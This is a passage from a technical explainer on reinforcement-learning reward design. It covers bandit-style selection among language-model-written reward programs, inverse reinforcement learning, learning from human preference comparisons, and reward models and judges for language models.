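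Successive halving can drop the best candidate if it starts slowly. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) applied the method to models that turn random noise, step by step, into an image or a robot's action. The candidates were different ways of weighting those steps in training. Halving took about half as much computation as trying every candidate and matched or beat the standard weighting on most tasks, but it missed the best candidate on one robot task. Bad luck can also eliminate a good candidate, because the same reward can succeed with one random seed and stall with another.

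### Bandits and regret

Mathematicians study this kind of choice as the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines ("arms"), each with a fixed but unknown average payout, and plays one in each round. Regret is the amount the gambler loses by not playing the best machine every time. If machine A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and machine B pays 1 with probability 0.5, splitting 100 plays equally gives an expected regret of 50 × 0.1 = 5.

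Always playing the machine with the best average so far can be much worse. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A fails on its first play and B pays. A's average is then 0 and B's stays above 0, so the gambler never tries A again and loses an average of 0.1 per play compared with playing A.

Several standard rules avoid this trap. Epsilon-greedy usually plays the machine with the highest average so far but sometimes picks one at random. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each machine's average. Like the count bonus for states, it shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times that machine has been played. Exp3 picks at random, with higher probabilities for machines that have paid well, and does not assume that payouts stay fixed.

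Choosing among candidate rewards is harder than choosing among slot machines with fixed odds, because trying a candidate also trains its policy. Another round of training usually improves the policy, so its early scores go out of date, and the candidate that leads after an hour may not lead after ten. The goal is also different, because the designer wants one good policy at the end and does not mind if the others scored badly along the way.

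### How ORSO works

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, adapted the bandit approach to rewards. The name stands for online reward selection and policy optimisation, and the method works as follows:

1. A language model writes K reward programs. ORSO runs a random policy under each and rejects programs that crash or return infinite or undefined values.
2. ORSO creates K policies, one for each reward.
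3. A selection rule picks one candidate, and the learner continues training its policy for about a hundredth of a normal training run.
4. ORSO scores that policy on the task reward.
5. It updates its estimates for the candidate and returns to step 3.

Step 4 has to use the task reward because the candidates' own rewards are not comparable. For example, doubling a candidate's reward would double the agent's return without changing its behaviour.

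No selection rule can help if all K rewards are bad. ORSO therefore generates a new set once one candidate has received a full run's worth of training, or once every candidate in a later set has fallen too far behind the best earlier policy. Half of the new rewards are revisions of the best one so far. The rest are written from scratch, so that the search doesn't keep refining a poor first attempt. Policy training then starts over.

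### Regret balancing

The selection rule that worked best in ORSO came from *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2023). It is designed to keep every candidate's total regret about equal. Because a weak candidate adds more regret in each round, it gets fewer rounds of training than a strong one.

The rule cannot measure regret directly, because nobody knows the best possible score. It gives each candidate a coefficient d and estimates its total regret as

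d × √n,

where n is the number of rounds the candidate has had. All candidates start with the same minimum value of d, and the rule always trains the one with the lowest estimate. After each round it compares that candidate's average score with the highest average in the set. If the shortfall is greater than d/√n plus a margin for noise, d was too low, and the rule doubles it.

Suppose one candidate has d = 1 and another has d = 2. Their estimates are equal when the first has had four times as many rounds, so it gets 80% of the training. In *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, Afshar and Pacchiano (2025) derived the general formula, in which each candidate's share is proportional to 1/d². When they used the rule to choose among three neural networks on four Atari games, the best network got 41% to 58% of the training. A network that failed on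 almost every game still got 19% to 28%, so the rule reduces wasted training but is far from eliminating it.

### When two learning curves cross

Suppose a designer is training a robot to walk with two candidate rewards. Reward A pays for speed, and the robot soon learns to lunge forward and fall. Reward B pays for balance first. The task score is the share of the course that the robot completes:

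| Rounds of training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The designer has 14 rounds. If the designer gives each candidate reward two rounds and then commits to the leader, they will choose A, and the robot will never get beyond 50%. Dividing the rounds equally lets the robot reach 90% with B.

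The result of regret balancing depends on the minimum value of d. Suppose the minimum is 0.1 and there is no margin for noise. After two rounds each, A's average is 0.15 and B's is 0. The rule allows a shortfall of only 0.1/√2, or 0.07, so it doubles B's coefficient and does not return to B until A has had eight rounds. B's third round raises its average to just 0.03, so the coefficient doubles again and the rule does not return to B until A has had 48 rounds. With a minimum of 1, the rule allows a shortfall of 0.71 after two rounds, so it keeps alternating, and B reaches 90% on the 14th round. But the higher minimum also means spending more rounds on a candidate that really is bad. If training continued, the rule would not start to favour B until each candidate had had nearly 20 rounds.

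Part of the difficulty is that averages lag behind current performance. After seven rounds each, A and B have the same average, although B's policy is now much better. Ordinary bandit rules can fail in the same way. Afshar and Pacchiano used simulated robots to test six rules for choosing a learning algorithm's step size. UCB led early in training but then levelled off, because it kept choosing the step size that had been best at the start.

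### What the guarantee assumes

Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on the regret of every candidate i:

regret of i ≤ 6d\* √(n\* + 1) + 5c √((n\* + 1) · ln(K ln T / δ))

Here n\* is the number of rounds the best candidate has had, d\* is its true regret coefficient at that point, and T is the total number of rounds. In the second term, which allows for noise, c is a constant and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Because of the square root, regret grows more slowly than the number of training rounds. If d\* = 1 and we ignore the noise term, a candidate stuck 0.4 below the best possible score can have had at most about 1,500 rounds by the time the best candidate has had 10,000.

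The proof assumes that one candidate dominates throughout. After any number of rounds, its total expected score must be at least as high as every other candidate's, and its average must keep rising. The walking example breaks this assumption, since A has the higher total for the first six rounds and B has it from the eighth. If the assumption held and scores had no noise, a designer could train every candidate for one round and keep the leader. The dominant candidate may start slowly, but only if all the others start at least as slowly. The assumption therefore excludes the cases that make choosing a reward hard, in which the best candidate starts behind the others.

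Pacchiano and colleagues have a more general bound that covers crossing curves. It limits the total regret across all K candidates to the order of

D·K·√T + D²·√(KT),

ignoring logarithms, where D is the largest value that the best candidate's coefficient has ever had. If 90% is the best possible score in the walking example, B's coefficient peaks at 1.61 after five rounds and would fall to 0.38 by round 100 if there were no minimum. The general bound uses the square of the peak, so a slow start counts permanently. They cite earlier work showing that no method can avoid the square in general.

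Neither bound explains ORSO's results in practice, so the case for ORSO has to rest on the experiments. The main ones ran for 500 to 1,500 rounds in total, with sets of up to 16 candidates. When the best candidate has had 100 rounds, the bound from Zhang and colleagues still allows the weak candidate about 150, although their proof shows that any candidate gets at most one round more than the best.

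### ORSO's results

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six tasks in the IsaacGym simulator: balancing a pole, balancing a ball, making a four-legged robot run, making a humanoid run, and turning an object with each of two robot hands. GPT-4 wrote the candidate rewards. They tried budgets equivalent to 5, 10 or 15 normal training runs and sets of 4, 8 or 16 rewards, and ran each combination three times. They mainly compared ORSO with naive selection, which trains each candidate to the end, as Eureka does.

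At the largest budget, ORSO's average task reward was 56% higher than naive selection's. Once the budget reached 10 runs, ORSO on average matched or beat the simulator developers' rewards. Zhang and colleagues estimated from the time per training iteration that naive selection would need up to eight graphics cards in parallel to reach the level of the human-designed rewards as quickly as ORSO did on one. Their claim that ORSO needs up to eight times less computation is based on this estimate. A laboratory with more than eight cards could still finish sooner by training with all the candidate rewards at once, though they did not test a parallel version of ORSO.

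Regret balancing was the best selection rule on average, closely followed by Exp3. Both did better than UCB, epsilon-greedy and explore-then-commit, but even these simpler rules beat naive selection by a wide margin. Explore-then-commit gave each candidate only five rounds, about 5% of a normal run, before choosing one for the rest of the set's training, so early scores must have been fairly informative on these tasks. Most of the gain came from not training every candidate to the end, and less came from the choice of rule.

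The choice of selection rule mattered more with many candidates. On the four-legged running task, Zhang and colleagues also tried sets of 48 and 96 rewards, with a budget of 15 runs and no new rewards added during training. With 96 candidates, equal shares would have given each about 16% of a normal run. The greedier rules did not beat the human-designed reward on average, and Exp3 spent too long exploring. Regret balancing consistently found a good reward. To check its choices, Zhang and colleagues then trained policies separately under all 96 rewards, and found that it had chosen the best, the fifth best and the eighth best, among others. This is the strongest evidence for regret balancing itself, though it comes from one task with five seeds.

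These results depend on a task reward that a program can compute quickly and that separates the candidates early. In the long corridor, where every policy scores 0 until an agent first reaches the goal, no selection rule could do better than dividing training equally among the candidates before that happened. ORSO also keeps only one policy per reward, so an unlucky seed can make a good reward look bad. For unreliable learners, Afshar and Pacchiano suggest including several copies of each. If each run independently has a 30% chance of failing, all four copies of a learner fail less than 1% of the time. However, using four copies makes the set of candidates four times as large, and the regret bound grows with the number of candidates.

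There is little independent evidence on ORSO. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* benchmarks 14 methods, but ORSO is not one of them. Its tests of how to divide candidates among rounds gave every candidate the same amount of training, so they did not measure how much training ORSO can save.

### Sharing experience between candidates

Each ORSO policy learns only from its own experience, while *LaRes* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lets agents learn from each other's. Like ORSO, it has a language model write a population of reward programs and trains a separate agent under each, but it stores all the agents' experience in one shared memory, along with every program's reward for each step. A move from cell 1 to cell 2 of the corridor might be worth 0.5 under one program and 0.2 under another, and both agents can learn from it. This requires an off-policy learner, one that can learn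 from actions another policy chose. PPO, which ORSO used, is not designed to reuse experience in this way.

When agents share data, the algorithm must choose which one collects the next batch. *LaRes* uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for how good each agent is, draws one random value from each distribution and picks the agent with the highest value. Suppose one agent has succeeded in six of ten attempts and another in one of two. If every success rate was considered equally likely at the start, the second agent is picked about 38% of the time. Its observed success rate is slightly lower, but its true rate is much less certain after only two attempts. Its chance of being picked falls as evidence against it builds up.

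From time to time, the language model rewrites the less successful rewards using the best one as a guide, and their agents restart as copies of the best agent. *LaRes* then recalculates the stored rewards with the new programs. A sudden change of reward can ruin a policy because its estimates of future reward no longer apply, so *LaRes* rescales the new rewards and limits how far the network's parameters can move. It reports better final performance than strong baselines with less experience. Sharing experience probably reduces simulation more than computation, because each agent's network still needs its own training.

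Other recent systems also carry learning from one reward to the next. *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ROSKA, which starts training on each new candidate reward from a blend of the best policy so far and a random network. It uses short trial runs to choose the blend, and only the best candidate gets extended training. This reduces the training needed, but a reward may then score well because of the policy that training started from. In BIRD's tests, starting from the best earlier policy brought no clear benefit. *LLM-ALSO* (2026), a system for teams of agents, checks the helper reward at intervals during one training run and can replace it. One of its comparison methods keeps the reward from an initial search of the same size, which helps to show whether switching rewards improves results.

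The same reasoning applies to whole searches. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) ran one language-model search ten times with identical settings and found that some runs got stuck at low scores. It therefore runs several searches and uses a bandit rule to decide which one gets the next round of model calls.

### A third view, or cheaper optimisation?

ORSO can reasonably be seen as just a form of optimisation that uses less computation. It shares Singh, Lewis and Barto's goal of finding the reward whose trained agent scores highest on the task. With unlimited computing power, a designer could fully train an agent on every candidate several times and would not need a selection rule. Regret balancing is not specific to rewards either, since Afshar and Pacchiano use the same rule to choose networks and step sizes.

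It can be called exploration because the selection rule deliberately trains candidates that look worse, in case their estimated value is wrong. A search that only follows the best current score never does this. The mathematics is also close to that of novelty bonuses, since uncertainty shrinks as 1/√n in both. In *LaRes* and *LLM-ALSO*, the final policy comes from a sequence of rewards, and the best next reward depends on what the agent has already learned. Training every fixed reward to the end would therefore not give the same result, even with unlimited computing power.

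ORSO is better described as optimisation, because it explores only to save training on a problem that optimisation has already defined. Systems that change the reward during training are harder to classify, although a designer could still describe them as optimising a schedule of rewards instead of a single reward. In either case, exploring rewards does not replace exploring states. A novelty bonus changes what the agent is rewarded for and can lead it to a goal it has never reached, whereas a selection rule only divides training among the candidate rewards. If none of those rewards leads any agent to the goal, the designer needs a better candidate, which could be a reward with a novelty bonus.

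## Reward design as inference: learning what is wanted from behaviour and judgments

Almost every method described so far needs a task score that a program can compute, and for many tasks nobody can write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A person who wants scrambled eggs still knows what they want, and both how they scramble an egg and which of two attempts they prefer are evidence of it. On the inference view, designing a reward means estimating the true reward from such evidence and keeping track of how uncertain the estimate is.

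Inferring the reward separates what people want from what happens to train one agent well. In Sorg's fishing experiment, the best reward for a short-lived agent penalised fish, even though the designer valued fish far more than worms. That reward suited the agent but did not describe the designer's aim. Inference can also show when the evidence fits two rewards equally well, which a search for the best-performing reward does not. The designer can then collect evidence to tell the two apart.

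The alternative is to copy the person's behaviour without inferring a reward, but the copy can at best match the person and gives no guidance when circumstances change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) argue in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that predicting what people will do in a changed environment requires knowing the specific reward they face, not just some reward consistent with their past behaviour.

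### Rewards that explain a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal, meaning that in every state, no other action leads to a higher expected return than the one the policy takes.

Many different rewards can be consistent with the same behaviour. Suppose a person in the five-cell corridor always steps right, and the reward is 1 for arriving in cell 4 plus x for each move right. With γ = 0.9, always stepping right is optimal for any x between about −0.21 and 0.27. Below that range, the penalty for walking outweighs the reward for arriving, and above it, pacing back and forth gives a higher return. So the person may enjoy each step, mildly dislike it or not care. A reward of 0 everywhere is also consistent with the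 behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

Ng and Russell therefore chose, from the rewards that fit, the one under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. In the corridor, the margins in the four cells add up to 0.59 when x = 0 and to 0.72 when x = −0.1. Without a strong enough penalty, this rule would select a reward under which the person dislikes walking right, although nothing in the walk supports this.

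The ambiguity matters if the designer wants to know what the expert cares about, but not if the designer only wants to copy a skill. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance travelled or number of collisions. A policy that matches the expert's expected feature totals then earns the same expected return, whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance without necessarily recovering the expert's reward.

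### Weighing candidate rewards by Bayes' rule

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single answer with a probability for every candidate reward. They begin with a prior, which states how plausible each reward is before any evidence, and assume that the person chooses better actions more often:

probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(α · Q\*(s, a))

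Here Q\* is the return from taking action a and then acting optimally, and α measures confidence in the person's competence. At α = 0 the person acts at random, and when α is large they almost never make a mistake. Researchers call this model Boltzmann-rational. Bayes' rule multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

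The table applies this to the corridor with α = 10 and four rewards that start out equally likely.

| Candidate reward | Probability of four moves right | Posterior after one walk | Posterior after three walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for arrival | 0.41 | 59% | 86% |
| 1 for arrival, 0.2 per move right | 0.22 | 32% | 14% |
| 0 everywhere | 0.06 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 1 for arrival, 0.5 per move right | 0.00007 | 0.01% | almost 0% |

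The last reward explains the first three moves about as well as the first one does. The final move rules out the last reward, because a person with that reward would have turned back at cell 3 to keep collecting.

The top two rewards both make the walk optimal, so only the lack of mistakes separates them. Stepping left in cell 3 loses the person 0.19 when only arrival is rewarded, but only 0.048 when each move right earns 0.2, so the model predicts more mistakes in the second case. This inference is only as reliable as the assumed value of α. The data also can't determine the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward and halving α gives exactly the same probabilities.

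The prior can express what the designer already believes about the reward. A Laplacian prior, which puts most of its weight near zero, suits tasks where few states matter. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under such a prior, provided the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The algorithm's penalty on large rewards therefore amounts to an assumption about what people tend to want.

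An agent with an uncertain reward estimate can average the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and follow the best policy for the average. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this minimises the expected loss. The result holds because a policy's return is linear in the rewards. In the corridor, the average reward after one walk is 0.91 for arrival and 0.064 per move right, and the best policy is to walk straight to cell 4.

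In tests on random simulated environments with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies had lower loss. The demonstrators were programs that behaved reasonably close to optimally, so these results are little evidence of how well the method works with human demonstrators.

### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

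Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential rule to whole paths instead of single actions:

P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Z

Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path whose total reward is 1 higher than another's is e (about 2.7) times as likely. Many distributions over paths would reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals, but this one has the highest entropy, meaning it adds no further preference between paths.

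Modelling a driver's choice as one between whole paths or as a series of separate actions can give different results when roads branch. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes. One leaves the starting point by its own road, and the other two share a road before they split. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that chooses action by action gives the separate route a probability of one half and the others one quarter each. If drivers used all three equally, the action model could fit their behaviour only by attributing to them a preference they don't have.

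Learning the weights is simple in principle. Each weight changes in proportion to its feature's total in the demonstrations minus the total expected under the model. For example, if two routes differ only in one left turn, drivers might choose the route with the turn 27% of the time. When the weight on left turns is 0, the model's probability for that route is 50%, so the update lowers the weight. The update reaches zero when the weight is about −1, because e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 1) ≈ 0.27.

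Ziebart and colleagues used this method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and tested the models on 7,403 trips not used in training.

| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted |
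|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Widest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Exponential in actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Exponential in paths (maximum entropy) | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The differences were statistically significant but modest, and assuming that drivers want the fastest route already predicts most of each trip. The test also measures only route prediction, and two sets of weights can predict the same routes while implying that drivers care about different things.

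The path formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. For random environments, later work uses maximum causal entropy, which assumes that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. For large problems, Yu and colleagues describe an adversarial version, in which a network is trained to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. The agent trains on a reward derived from this network until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the expert's.

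### Learning from comparisons

Nobody can demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged robot, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They related the answers to a reward through the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons:

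P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two clips. The probability that the person prefers A depends only on the difference R_A − R_B. It is 50% when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

Training adjusts a reward model, here a neural network, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is

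loss = −ln P(the clip the person chose).

If the model's total for clip A is 1 higher than its total for clip B and the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two totals closer together. For a person who picks A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the totals differ by about 1. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out pairs that people could not compare.

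The formula assigns almost no probability to mistakes on obvious pairs, so one careless click can have a large effect. With a difference of 10, a wrong answer has a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which limits the loss to about 3.

Comparisons can also distinguish between rewards that fit a demonstration equally well. In the corridor, the walk fitted both a reward for arrival alone and one with 0.2 per move right. A designer could show two clips in which the agent never arrives, one with two moves right and one with none. If only arrival matters, the person chooses at random. If each move right is worth 0.2, they prefer the clip with two moves 60% of the time. Telling 60% from 50% reliably would take about 200 comparisons, so even a well-chosen question can require many answers when the difference in reward is small.

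### Choosing what to ask

People's time is limited, so the choice of questions matters. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. They generated about ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

Disagreement between the models is different from an even prediction. If the three models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, the variance is 0.107, and the person's answer will show which of them is wrong. If all three give it a 50% chance, the variance is 0. They all predict that the person is indifferent, so the answer would probably be random. RUNE uses similar disagreement as an exploration bonus.

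On some tasks this rule did worse than choosing pairs at random. Three models trained on overlapping data estimate uncertainty only crudely, and they may disagree about pairs that are irrelevant to good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues suggest choosing questions by the expected value of their answers instead, so that the agent asks only when an answer could change what it does, but this value is much harder to estimate.

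### What people could teach in 2017

The experiments compared agents that learned from human comparisons with agents trained directly on each benchmark's own reward, the "true" reward. On eight simulated movement tasks, agents that learned from 700 human comparisons performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons generated by a program from the true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on it directly, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually led to success.

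Seven Atari games were harder, and agents trained with 5,500 human comparisons per game made substantial progress on most of them but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Q\*bert they never passed the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro they beat ordinary reinforcement learning because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, which gave the agents a dense reward that nobody had to write.

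The simulated robot learned to backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons made in under an hour, although the task had no existing reward. Each of the main experiments with human answers took between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time. These results mattered because earlier work on human feedback had used much simpler tasks. But each task had only one run with human answers, so luck may have affected the individual results.

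The timing of the questions also mattered. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model was trained only on clumsy behaviour and learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. People need to keep judging as the agent improves, because each new policy reaches situations that were not in the reward model's training data.

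### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

More data removes some of the uncertainty about a reward, but part of it remains even with unlimited observations. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much for a person whose behaviour follows the maximum entropy model. They assume that the observer knows the environment, the discount factor, the weight λ on randomness, and the exact probability π(a|s) of every action. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward produces this behaviour and makes v the value function:

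f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state)

The behaviour does not restrict v, so one number per state remains unknown. The corridor has four cells with two actions each, so there are eight rewards to find. The observer sees four independent probabilities, one per cell, which leaves four unknowns.

For example, we could add 1 to the reward for both actions in cell 3 and subtract 0.9 from the reward for entering that cell. The person loses 0.9 on entering and gains 1 on the next move, which is worth 0.9 after discounting. These cancel, so the person behaves the same way and no number of observed walks can reveal the change.

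Observing behaviour under the same reward but different conditions can fix this. The disguise in cell 3 works only when γ = 0.9. A person with γ = 0.5 would value the later gain at 0.5, so the same change would alter their behaviour. Cao and colleagues proved that two observed policies determine the reward up to an added constant if the discount factors or transition rules differ enough. Specifically, no non-constant disguise for the first case can have the same effect on the reward as a non-constant disguise for the second. Two known discount factors meet this condition in the corridor, but *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how a pair of environments can still fail it.

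A known deadline can also help, because a person with one move left has no reason to think beyond the immediate reward. If the reward stays the same over time and the final payoff is known, the way behaviour changes as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant. In an environment without randomness, this works if the person can stay put at the start and has at least one more step than they need to reach any state.

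These theorems assume perfect observation. When the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward. A designer also rarely knows anyone's discount factor, and is even less likely to find two people who want the same things but have different, known discount factors.

### When nobody knows how well the person plans

All these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They described a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy and which captures all the person's biases. They proved that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A person who walks to cell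 4 may want to be there and plan well, or may hate being there and reliably choose the worst action available.

Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because a perverse planner can be perverse everywhere. An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both planner and reward, and show that three useless explanations are always close to the simplest possible:

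- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs the observed policy regardless of the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they do, and the planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

Simplicity also fails to separate any sensible explanation from one that reverses both the reward and the planner, since the reversal takes only a few extra lines of code. These proofs hold for programming languages that can express such basic operations briefly. The paper also conjectures that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones, citing the variety of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of them.

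The theorem is less limiting in practice than it may suggest, because nobody infers rewards without assuming something about rationality. Assuming that people mostly do what helps them rules out the mirror image. But observed behaviour alone cannot establish that assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative because it defines what counts as a mistake.

### A wrong model of how people choose

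A designer who has to assume a model of human choice also needs to know how wrong that model can be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) answers this for three standard models, assuming unlimited data. The weaker of its two standards of success requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

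| Assumed model | Errors that keep the optimal policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None; the ranking is uncertain even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person's most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones | Only a wrong value of α |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

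The Boltzmann-rational model is therefore by far the safest of the three for finding good behaviour. It still works when people are careless, but not when their most common choice is a mistake, as with a bad habit or a systematic bias. If the agent cannot reach the best policy, the designer also needs to rank the imperfect ones correctly, and for that even this model allows almost no error.

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions make no difference. Suppose a person can have a snack worth 1 on the next move or a meal worth 3 on the third move. With γ = 0.5, the meal is worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 to them now, so they choose the snack slightly more often. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9, but otherwise has the right model, would infer from the same choices that the meal is worth 0.75 / 0.81 ≈ 0.93, less than the snack. If both were one move away,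 an agent with this reward would fetch the snack, although the person values the meal three times as much.

The models also fail if the observer is wrong about how the environment works. The same failure occurs when the people being observed are mistaken about their surroundings, because they act on a different transition rule from the one in the observer's model.

Narrowing the set of possible rewards can help. For example, if only one transition in the environment has a nonzero reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so using the wrong one does no harm. If the true reward belongs to such a set with 95% probability, and the algorithm searches within that set, the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. Most restrictions that people use in practice, such as making the reward a weighted sum of features, do not automatically have this effect.

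These theorems count any difference in the optimal policies, however small, as a failure, so they are best read as a list of assumptions that need checking. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct answer, and they later replaced the yes-or-no standard with a measure of distance. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions under which the error in the reward stays below a chosen threshold even when the model is wrong.

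Comparisons have similar problems. If people click the wrong button on 5% of the most obvious pairs, the plain Bradley–Terry model can never infer a reward difference above ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. A clip with a minor flaw and a clip with a disaster can then be rated equally far below a good one. Allowing for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, corrects this error if the assumed rate is about right.

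### Reward models for language models

The Bradley–Terry loss is still a standard way to train reward models for language models. Usually, a final layer that outputs one number is added to a pretrained language model, which is then trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists several weaknesses of this design. A single number does not explain the judgment behind it, and adding the scoring layer can distort what the model learned in pretraining, so it performs worse on unfamiliar text.

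Models that score each step of an argument can also give high scores to steps that follow a mistake, if they treat each step as a separate classification task. For example, a solution might say that 7 × 8 = 54 and then correctly add 6 to get 60. Newer models such as CRM score each step by a probability that depends on all the steps before it, so the addition no longer gets full credit.

Generative reward models use the language model's ability to generate text. Some score a step by the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the step is correct. Others, often called judges, write a critique before they choose an answer. The critique makes the judgment easier to inspect, and using judges replaces expensive human labels, but the survey notes that judges tend to favour their own answers and answers in certain positions.

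These biases are errors in the choice model, because Bradley–Terry assumes that only quality affects the choice. Suppose answer A is better by 0.5 and the judge adds 1 to whichever answer comes first. A then wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. Asking in both orders and averaging gives 60%, close to the correct 62%. Averaging does not reduce a judge's preference for its own writing, because that preference is the same in either position. A designer can reduce it by using a judge from a different model family, or by checking a sample against human choices.

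### Rubrics and vision-language judges

A rubric makes the judge's standard explicit. People or a language model write a list of criteria, the judge checks each one, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. Rubrics suit tasks such as medical advice or essay writing, where a program cannot check the answer but an expert can say what a good one contains.

Weighting the criteria brings back an old difficulty, which is that a dangerous answer can score as well as a better one. Suppose a rubric gives 0.5 for the correct dose of a drug, 0.3 for a warning about side effects and 0.2 for clear writing. An answer with only the correct dose scores 0.5, and so does a clear answer with a good warning and a dangerous dose. The designer can withhold all reward unless the dose is correct, but only after foreseeing the problem. Another option is to learn the weights from people's choices. ArmoRM,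 a reward model that scores several qualities separately, also learns how to combine them.

For robotics and other visual tasks, Yu and colleagues describe two ways to derive rewards from vision-language models, which process both images and text. The first uses the similarity between an image of the current state and a written description of the task as the reward. This gives a reward at every step without hand-written code. The second uses the model to judge which of two images is closer to the goal, then trains a reward model on those judgments.

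ERA-U's success on the BIRD benchmark shows that a vision-language judge can be good enough to guide a search over reward programs. But ranking a few dozen finished policies is easier than supplying the reward at every step, which gives the learner millions of chances to find behaviour that the judge overrates.

### Inverse reinforcement learning on text

Language models can learn from demonstrations as well as comparisons. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrations are answers written by experts. In adversarial training, a reward model learns to distinguish the experts' answers from the language model's, and the language model is trained to increase the reward its answers receive. This method doesn't need pairs of answers, and the only human judgment it requires is the choice of whose writing to learn from.

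In text generation, the next state is always the old text with the chosen token added. This avoids one of the problems that Skalse and Abate identified, because the observer cannot be wrong about the environment. The path formula of Ziebart and colleagues is also exact in this setting, because nothing happens by chance after a token is chosen.

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the probability of every action in every state, but a dataset usually has one expert answer per prompt, and few long passages recur. The reward model therefore has to generalise from other prompts. It may also separate expert answers from others by length, formatting or favourite phrases, because these are easier to detect than sound reasoning. The language model would then learn to imitate an expert's style rather than the reasoning. People who compare answers can make the same mistake, but a designer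 can at least ask them to compare two answers in the same style, one of which is wrong.

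## Inference from a reward the designer has already written

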